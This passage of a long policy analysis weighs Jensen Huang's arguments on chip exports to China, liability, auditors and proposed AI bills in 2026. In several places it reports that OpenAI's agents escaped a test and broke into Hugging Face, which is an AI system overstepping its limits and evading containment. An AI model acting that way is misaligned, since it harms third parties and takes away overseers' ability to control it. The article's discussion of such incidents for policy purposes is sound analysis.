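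Huang replied that China already had enough computing hardware. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of ordinary hardware, though he gave no figure, and that China has plenty of it. By his account, China makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of the world's AI researchers, as well as spare electricity and empty data centres already connected to power.

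Huang thinks cheap electricity makes up for weak chips. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a denser and more efficient chip. Export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck at about 7 nanometres while Nvidia's supplier has moved to 3. Huang says this hardly matters to a country with abundant electricity. AI calculations can run side by side, so a Chinese company can link four or ten times as many old chips and pay the larger electricity bill. He added that developers had trained most of today's models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he called essentially equal to 7-nanometre chips. This slightly overstates how close China is, since Hopper chips come from a more advanced process.

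Huang also believes algorithms matter more than transistors. Transistors now improve by about 25% a year, he said, while good computer science can make a model ten times as efficient. One of his examples was the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a neural network works on each token. He thinks a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese researchers to become very good at designing efficient algorithms.

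Huang thinks export controls give up a huge market without stopping China, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from the Chinese company Huawei, which had just had its best year ever. Chinese companies also publish many of the leading open models. If they tune those models for Huawei's chips, countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East that adopt the models will want Huawei's hardware too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for America if the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

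Huang doesn't want to sell China everything. He told Patel that Americans should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them, and that Nvidia should compete abroad with the rest.

### What a lead is good for

Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he cared about who got there first. He cited estimates that China can make about a tenth as much compute as the United States has, and argued that this lets American labs reach each dangerous ability before Chinese labs do. Anthropic had used its lead to give American companies early access to Mythos, so they could fix their software before anyone else had a comparable model. He also pointed out that a million copies of a hacking model are much more dangerous than a thousand, and that every copy needs chips to run.

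Huang believes defenders can win by running more AI models than attackers. That belief supports Patel here, because selling chips to a possible attacker reduces the defenders' advantage.

When Patel said that any additional compute would help China, Huang asked him to acknowledge that any additional sale would help the American technology industry. Both statements are true, but Huang didn't address Patel's point. Patel then asked whether he accepted that selling chips had a potential downside, and Huang talked about the downside of losing the market. He came closest to conceding the point when Patel imagined a Chinese company reaching the next Mythos first, on Nvidia hardware. Huang said that would not be good, "so let's not let it happen".

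Amodei had argued against sales at the Davos forum in January, when the United States was moving to allow H200 exports. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. In the full remark, quoted in eWeek's *Davos 2026*, the seller then brags that Boeing made the casings. That ending was a reply to Huang's argument about American technology spreading abroad, since American parts in an enemy's missile would make nobody feel safer. Amodei said this although Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest in Anthropic.

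Huang told Patel it was "lunacy" to compare AI chips to nuclear weapons. He has a point, because a nuclear weapon has one use, while an H200 can also help design drugs. Patel then suggested enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. Huang called that a lousy analogy too, and said China can make its own chips.

The comparison between chips and uranium is better than Huang allows, but it doesn't support a total ban on selling chips to China. Countries sell one another enriched uranium, and American power stations bought it from Russia for decades. This trade is tolerable because power stations need only low-enriched fuel, and international inspectors can measure the enrichment and count the fuel. No such inspectors visit Chinese data centres to check what developers are training there. If they did, selling H200s would be much less risky.

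### Ten times the compute

A simple example shows how far better algorithms could make up for weaker chips. Suppose an American lab has ten units of compute and a Chinese lab has one, and that training a certain model takes 30 units of compute working for a month. The American lab finishes in 3 months and the Chinese lab in 30. In general:

training time = work the model needs ÷ (compute × efficiency of the algorithms)

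Now suppose someone finds algorithms that are ten times as efficient.

| Who uses the better algorithms | American lab | Chinese lab | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 30 months | 27 months |
| Only the Chinese lab | 3 months | 3 months | None |
| Both, to train the same model | 9 days | 3 months | Under 3 months |
| Both, to train a model that needs ten times the work | 3 months | 30 months | 27 months |

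Huang's argument works if only the Chinese lab improves. The American lab will probably improve too because, as Huang himself has said, Chinese developers publish so much of their work that American labs can use it. American labs publish less of theirs, so the leading American lab could easily end up with more good ideas than its Chinese rival.

But the third row supports Huang's position in a way he didn't mention. When both sides' algorithms improve, the Chinese lab still needs ten times as long as the American one to train a given model, but both times shrink, and so does the gap between them. If Mythos takes 9 days to train in America and 3 months in China, software companies have less than 3 months to fix the flaws it finds before the Chinese lab can train the same model. Better algorithms therefore leave less time to prepare for a known danger, whatever Washington does about chips.

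The last row shows why Patel's side still wants the lead. Labs usually put efficiency gains into a bigger model, which may have abilities nobody has seen before, and the lead in reaching those abilities is still 27 months. That time only helps if someone uses it to work on defence, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

In practice, nobody puts a whole country's compute into one training run. Huang was right that China could gather its chips in one place if it chose to, but how much that would achieve depends on how many chips it has.

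### How many chips can China make?

Huang's statements about who is ahead are hard to reconcile. On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states might produce 50 new sets of regulations while Beijing subsidised electricity for companies that used Chinese chips. Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by racing ahead. Fortune (2025) reported a month later that he considered Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, but thought anyone who doubted China's ability to manufacture was "missing a big idea".

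Huang told Patel that China had plenty of compute and also that the United States had 100 times more than anywhere else. Both could be true if dangerous AI needed very little compute, but then Nvidia's customers would be unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips.

Outside estimates of China's output are far lower than Huang's language suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, explain that the gap is about 25 times because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is weaker.

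Memory is currently Huawei's biggest constraint. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, to supply them with data. Huang told Patel that China has plenty of an older version of it, but Epoch AI found that limited supply is what restricts Huawei's production, even after counting foreign stockpiles and smuggled memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage should ease by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

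An earlier article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued for keeping the controls and reached a similar result from assumptions chosen to favour Huawei. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia would grow faster.

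SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 910C chip uses two, so 40 million dies would make 20 million chips. At that article's conversion rate, those chips would have about 10% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. That is a large output, and Huang is right that China won't run out of chips altogether. But SMIC also makes chips for phones and other products, and dies are of little use for AI without the memory.

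Huang told Patel that the Blackwell generation is 50 times as good as Hopper, though its transistors improved by only about 75%, because Nvidia redesigned everything around them. He meant that a country stuck with old transistors can still make progress through clever design. But the comparison also weakens his argument, because it means that a country whose chips only match Hopper is very far behind.

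Huang's claim that the controls have helped Huawei sell chips is better supported. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chips to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese factories can barely meet demand, but Nvidia's data-centre business still takes in $12 billion about every ten days.

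### Why is China only months behind?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that Chinese AI was just months behind America's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei said at the same forum that America was "many years ahead" in making chips, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Both may be right, since Hassabis was talking about AI and Amodei about chipmaking. But if compute decided everything, it would be hard to explain how China could be so close in AI while making so few chips.

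Huang attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers. The Trump administration gave a different explanation in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that set off Washington's debate about open models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, one of the barred Blackwell chips, and had used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that American officials had already spent months examining whether Chinese firms were getting advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad.

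Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale "distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, so the weaker one can gain some abilities without the research or compute that first produced them. Labs often distill their own models.

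*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the objections of several AI experts, who said that the government had not shown evidence and that copying a model's output isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in it. The article also cites Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. These dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's public answers. They don't rule out a smaller contribution, because a lab can add another model's answers in the last stage of training.

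The two accusations have different implications for chip sales. If Moonshot obtained barred Nvidia chips, it evidently didn't think China had plenty of its own. The controls would then be useful but need better enforcement, which the November rule on rented compute is meant to provide. If Moonshot distilled Fable, though, a lead in chips matters less than Patel assumed, because rivals can learn from the leader's models by becoming customers. A lab can prevent that by withholding a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos.

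If neither accusation is true, K3 is good evidence for Huang's belief in algorithms. According to Stan, Huang responded that America should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it.

### Would sales keep China on American technology?

Huang believes that selling chips to China now will tie Chinese developers to Nvidia for years. Patel doubted this because Tesla and Apple had sold very well in China, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. Huang answered that people switch cars easily but rarely switch the systems their software depends on. He mentioned x86, the Intel design that has run most personal computers since the 1980s, and Arm, which runs most phones.

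CUDA has long kept AI researchers on Nvidia's chips, which supports Huang's argument. But Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on three companies' chips. Switching between them takes a lot of engineering, though a large lab can do it, and a Chinese lab whose government wanted it to switch would have more reason to try.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them across the border. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter, but its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had stopped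 shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

The controls probably did make Beijing more distrustful of American suppliers, as Huang can reply. But the Chinese government had already set targets for making its own chips in its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, seven years before Washington restricted AI chips.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also give a sense of how much sales could add to China's compute. By a rough estimate, they hold nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100. If the world's AI compute was equivalent to 20 million H100s in May and doubles every seven months, it will grow by about 28 million during 2026. Nvidia's 60% share of that growth is about 17 million, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce at most 4% as much as Nvidia, or just under 700,000. This estimate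 is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China already has all the compute it needs.

Huang's fear that Chinese hardware will spread through the developing world is more plausible for the 2030s than for now. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei will sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027 and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Huawei can barely supply its customers at home, so it has few chips to export. Huang also told Patel that misguided policy had already driven America's telecommunications industry out of most of the world, but export controls had little to do with the industry's decline. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, never recovered from the dotcom crash and merged with France's Alcatel in 2006.

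### Talking to Chinese researchers

Huang told Patel that the safest approach to China was "having a dialogue". He said it was essential for American and Chinese AI researchers to talk, and for the two countries to agree on what not to use AI for. He blamed the lack of such talks on America's habit of treating China as an adversary, though he called China an adversary himself.

The US and Chinese governments have already held some talks on AI. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leading scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met regularly since 2023 to draw up joint statements on AI safety. But these efforts are small compared with what both countries spend on AI, and Huang is right to want more of them.

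The United States could hold AI safety talks with China without selling it chips. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union, but American and Soviet negotiators still agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. Scientists from both sides also met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957. The best evidence for Huang's worry is that talks can collapse when relations worsen. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it resents the chip controls too.

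An agreement on what not to do with AI would be hard to enforce. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show who is running a hacking model, and attackers disguise where they are working from.

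American and Chinese researchers could make faster progress on problems where cheating brings no advantage. If a Chinese lab learned from OpenAI's mistakes how to stop agents from escaping a test, Americans would be safer without having to check whether the lab was keeping a promise. Each side would still worry about giving away methods that also make models more capable, so accounts of accidents and techniques for containing them would be easiest to share.

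## What rules for AI would he accept?

An agreement with China would be hard to enforce, but American courts could enforce rules for American labs if Congress passed them. Huang has given different answers on whether Congress should. On 16 June 2026 he told Boak that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards. On 15 September he told the Dreamforce audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

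A week later, he explained to Klein, "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). So he thinks AI does need rules and already has them. Whether that is a good answer depends on what existing law can do about a dangerous AI system.

### Actual and theoretical harm

In early September Huang spoke to G20 officials in a public conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Gizmodo reported that he urged them not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm" and said companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely". The Standard reported in *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* that he wanted rules for real-world problems instead and said the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind.

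Lawmakers can do a lot of damage by regulating a danger before they understand it. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. Parliament kept some of these limits until 1896, by which time French and German firms were selling cars.

But waiting for the harm can be much worse. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that the drug harmed babies, but she held up approval because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, fewer than 20 of them American. Kelsey could hold up the drug because of a 1938 law that made companies provide evidence of safety before selling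 a medicine. Congress had passed it after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people.

The 1938 law was a response to an actual harm, and it later prevented one that nobody had foreseen. Huang's principle allows laws like that, and AI caused actual harm in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A few days after Washington used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Huang told Boak that the government must be "very specific about the risk" before it sets such controls. An agent that escapes from a test is a specific risk, so a law on how labs isolate and monitor their tests would meet both of his conditions. By mid-September, however, he opposed any new law.

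### Fifty sets of state rules

Huang was already objecting to state AI laws in December 2025. After meeting Trump to discuss chip exports, he warned that 50 different sets of rules would grind the industry to a halt, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

So far, frontier labs face far fewer than 50 sets of state rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. All three laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab can often comply with overlapping laws by following the strictest. For example, California gives labs 15 days to report most serious safety incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a lab that reports within 72 hours will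 usually satisfy both.

Companies that sell applications have a stronger complaint. State legislatures passed about 100 AI measures in 2025, on subjects from hiring to faked images, and a start-up selling hiring software nationwide may have to check dozens of them.

Unless courts strike down the state laws, Congress would have to pass a new law to replace them with a single national rule. Huang's statement that the country needs no new laws is therefore hard to reconcile with his complaint about the states.

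### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry slow how fast its models improve, to give safety work time to keep up. People in the industry call this pacing. Altman matched the proposal within hours, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier lab, agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*). Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the next trading day (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*).

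At the All-In Summit that day, 14 September, Huang advised AI labs to pause or pace themselves "if they feel that their company is out of control", as Scribner (2026) reported that afternoon in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. He gave the CBS interview, with its call to develop AI "as fast as we can", only four days later. Dina later misdated the summit remark to August, which makes it look as if Huang hardened his view over several weeks.

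The two remarks conflict less than their wording suggests, because Huang was telling a single company what to do if it lost control of its own systems. Amodei wants labs to slow down together before that happens. Huang told the summit that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that he wanted labs to strengthen their controls and testing instead of slowing down, citing competition with China as one reason.

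Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei and Huang separately at Dreamforce the next day. Amodei asked the audience to imagine running a car company that believes it has the best safety record when another carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. He thought the right response was "let's look at our own record". Huang often compares AI with cars too. But carmakers don't rely on one another's good intentions, because a federal regulator can order any of them to recall a car with bad brakes. A careful company therefore knows that a careless rival will have to fix its brakes as well.

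### Why a lab might not slow down alone

More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter about the same problem. According to Dina, the signatories wrote that rivalry between the labs makes it very hard for any one of them to slow down alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose two labs share $100 billion of sales a year. If they move at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one slows down, it loses $30 billion of its sales to the other. Suppose also that each lab that races makes accidents more likely, and that these accidents cost both labs $20 billion a year on average in lost customers and public trust. The first lab's yearly earnings are then:

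| | Other lab slows down | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab slows down | $50 billion | $0 |
| First lab races | $60 billion | $10 billion |

Each lab earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other lab does. So both race and earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had slowed down. This can happen even if the managers aren't reckless.

Huang rejected the idea that anyone was forcing the labs to release untested products. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein, and he didn't accept that some 400 million Americans were pushing them to do it. He said he could simply not launch a product he believed was unsafe. If a lab really had no way to contain its experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down".

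He is right that competition is no excuse. A carmaker that sells cars with bad brakes can't defend itself by saying its rivals were about to launch new models. Labs can also hold back alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused training a forthcoming model for two weeks after the July breach. But the employees' letter describes how companies are likely to behave, and Huang answered by saying how they ought to behave. The pressure he dismissed also comes less from the public than from rival labs and from investors who expect a lab to keep up with them.

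Huang has accepted a similar argument about his own company. In his written testimony to the Senate in December, he said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work in partnership. Like an AI lab, Nvidia could act alone, by refusing to sell to any customer it had doubts about. But a smuggler can buy from someone else, just as a customer can leave a lab that slows down for one that doesn't.

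### The antitrust suit

The labs propose to solve the collective-action problem by slowing down together, which may be illegal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow AI development, according to TechSpot. The plaintiffs say the plan is self-serving and would limit competition, while the companies present it as a safety measure.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses a private suit has to pay three times the damage it caused. Safety is a weak defence for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry that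 disagreed should ask Congress for an exemption. Labs that only share safety tests or accident reports have a better chance, because competitors have long been able to set common technical standards, but an agreement to slow the product itself would be much closer to what the engineers did.

Congress sometimes grants antitrust exemptions. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve agreements between competitors and protects the participants from antitrust suits. Officials used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The government takes part in such agreements and can end them, which makes it harder for companies to use them to raise prices.

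Huang told Klein it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability law so they could slow down. His suspicion is reasonable, since four of the strongest companies in an industry would gain a good deal from agreeing to compete less. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to Anthropic's call for labs to set joint safety standards.

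A law that binds every lab would solve the collective-action problem, as an agreement between labs would, but it wouldn't need an antitrust exemption because Congress would set the limit instead of the companies. Someone who distrusts agreements between labs has good reason to prefer such a law. Huang opposes both, which leaves labs restrained by their own judgement and the fear of being sued.

### How much could a lab lose in court?

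Huang thinks fear of liability is enough to make companies careful. He told Klein that a company that let a dangerous system out could face civil and even criminal liability, which he called "incredible".

In principle, liability could solve the collective-action problem without any agreement. Suppose courts in the example above made a racing lab pay an extra $15 billion a year on average for the harm it did to others. Racing would then earn $5 billion less than slowing down, whatever the other lab did, so both would slow down out of self-interest. Any average above $10 billion a year would have the same effect.

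The difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is less than the $13.8 trillion that the International Monetary Fund estimated Covid would cost the world economy. The average harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. But the lab would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, so its own average loss is 1% of that, or $5 billion. That is only half of what would change its mind in the example. In general:

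company's average loss = chance of the harm × the harm or the company's value, whichever is smaller

| Harm | Chance each year | Average harm each year | Average loss to a $500 billion company | Share it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | 1% | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
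| $100 trillion | 1% | $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% |

Suppose the lab could halve the risk of the $10 trillion accident by spending $20 billion a year on safety. This would prevent $50 billion of harm a year on average, so it is clearly worth it for society. But it would save the lab only $2.5 billion a year, so its shareholders would be better off without it. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem, because someone who can't pay a court judgment has little reason to fear one.

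Huang's approach works well for the accidents in the top half of the table, which are by far the most common. It is also consistent with his other views. If the worst thing an AI system can do is a bad data breach, existing liability law covers it, and the events in the bottom half of the table won't happen. People who accept even a small chance of a catastrophe have much less reason to rely on lawsuits.

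### Bigger companies, insurance and prison

The share of a very large harm that a lab would pay grows with the lab's value. Boak wrote in June that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth more than $1 trillion once their shares trade publicly. A company worth $1 trillion would pay 10% of a $10 trillion harm, while Google's parent company, worth about $4 trillion at the start of 2026, would pay 40%. So liability puts the least pressure on newer labs, because they are worth less.

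Compulsory insurance would help more. If the lab in the example had to insure itself for a further $500 billion, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $5 billion a year. Its average cost would rise to $10 billion, enough to cancel the advantage of racing. The lab would also have to pay the premium every year, long before any accident, and insurers would want to inspect the lab before setting the premium.

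American nuclear power stations have a somewhat similar system. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of any larger accident among themselves, up to about $16 billion. In return, Congress capped their liability. The operators also need a government licence. Congress would have to pass a new law to make insurance compulsory for AI, and insurers might refuse to provide it. In 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers also couldn't cover the worst cases, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have roughly $700 billion of capital between them.

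Criminal law avoids the problem of bankruptcy, because a chief executive can go to prison whatever the company is worth. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, who had run the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to break federal mine safety standards, and he spent a year in prison. Prosecutors could win that case because Congress had already passed safety standards for mines. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, prosecutors put only one person on trial, a test pilot, and the jury acquitted him.

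Prosecutors would have a harder time with an AI agent. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Product liability law mostly covers products a company has sold, and OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence, but it would have had to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would, and there is no settled standard for testing AI agents. Applying existing laws, as Huang wants, would therefore work much better if someone first wrote such a standard.

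The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a lab causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, courts should add punitive damages for the risk it took. The lab would then pay before a catastrophe happens, while it still has the money. This stays close to Huang's approach because it relies on lawsuits rather than licences. But judges and juries would have to estimate how likely the huge accident had been, and Huang says nobody can know that kind of number.

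### Who would hire the auditors?

Huang did support one thing the lab employees asked for, third-party safety auditors. This is a concession, because an outside auditor is useful only if a lab's own account of its safety may be wrong.

How well audits work depends largely on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad report. In the 1930s, for example, Congress made independent financial audits compulsory for publicly traded companies, but the companies still chose and paid their auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditors.

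A lab that hired its own safety auditor could dismiss the auditor or withhold records if no law prevented it. Huang's support for auditors may have little effect if he also opposes any law that would require them. He took a similar position on chips in December 2025, when he agreed that American companies should get "the best and the most and first", according to Webull, but opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have written that priority into law.

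In *Huang Testimony Screams “Regulate AI”* (2026), the law professor Ray Brescia argues that Huang's recent troubles discredit self-regulation. He writes that technology companies, left alone, will compromise national security to support their share price, and that the states should act together without waiting for Congress. The smuggling of Nvidia's chips doesn't quite support his case against self-regulation, because strict export rules already applied to them. It is better evidence against Huang's idea that the country can rely on its existing laws, which didn't keep the chips out of China even though Nvidia had a team responsible for following them.

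### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

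The FRONTIER Act was at first the bill closest to Huang's views. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill that Obernolte introduced in July would have set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that varied by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Huang supports auditors and dislikes differing state laws, so he would have had good reason to back it. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version has no binding federal safety standards and lets states keep stronger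 laws, so Huang would now get less of what he wants from it.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require labs to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. In effect it would make Huang's advice, "Don't ship the product", a legal requirement, but a regulator would decide whether the product was ready, a decision Huang leaves to the company. Klein challenged him on this, asking why anyone should trust the labs to police themselves. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent a breach like July's, in which a model escaped during testing.

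The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties, even when nobody intended it. That liability would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and it is the tool Huang prefers. But the draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which he would surely like least. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

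If Huang still holds the view he gave at Dreamforce, he would refuse all three. At Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said the country needed to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI and that she would fight for this in the next Congress, according to Hendrix. In his written statement to the hearing, which was about export controls, Huang said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully".

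## Are the warnings, or his reassurances, self-serving?

Huang suspects that the AI labs ask for rules because the rules would help them, while his critics suspect that he opposes rules because they would reduce his sales. Huang and the labs all have billions of dollars at stake, and Huang has the most.

### What Huang accuses the labs of

In January 2026 Huang raised the question of motive, saying of other chief executives that "obviously they're advocating for themselves", as quoted in Slashdot's *CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). Most chief executives, including Huang, advocate for themselves. In March he was still fairly generous about people who warn. Asked about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*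 (2026).

His accusations grew more specific over the summer. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He then told CBS News that the labs didn't want more laws and were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", as Hong reported.

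The July accusation describes something that does happen. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a mandatory safety audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of the revenue of a lab that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million.

Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in August. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had supported policies that slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of California's law on frontier models is some evidence for this. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would be exempt from them.

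Huang's suspicion is more convincing for open models. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply by switching its model off, but a company that had published its model's weights could not comply. Such a law would favour closed labs even if its supporters cared only about safety. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Amodei now says rules can leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but he would have to show how.

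Huang's accusation about cybersecurity is the weakest. He made it less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the problem was real. Eighteen days later, Nvidia released its own safety software for AI agents, and by Huang's reasoning Nvidia's motives would be suspect too.

Huang is partly right that the labs want relief from existing laws. An agreement among labs to slow down would probably need an antitrust exemption, and four labs already face a lawsuit over it. But Amodei has also asked for more regulation, proposing in June that the government be allowed to block the release of unsafe AI "in a narrow way", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). A company can want both a helpful rule and an exemption from an unhelpful one, but Huang has offered no evidence of what anyone at the labs intends.

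### Amodei's replies

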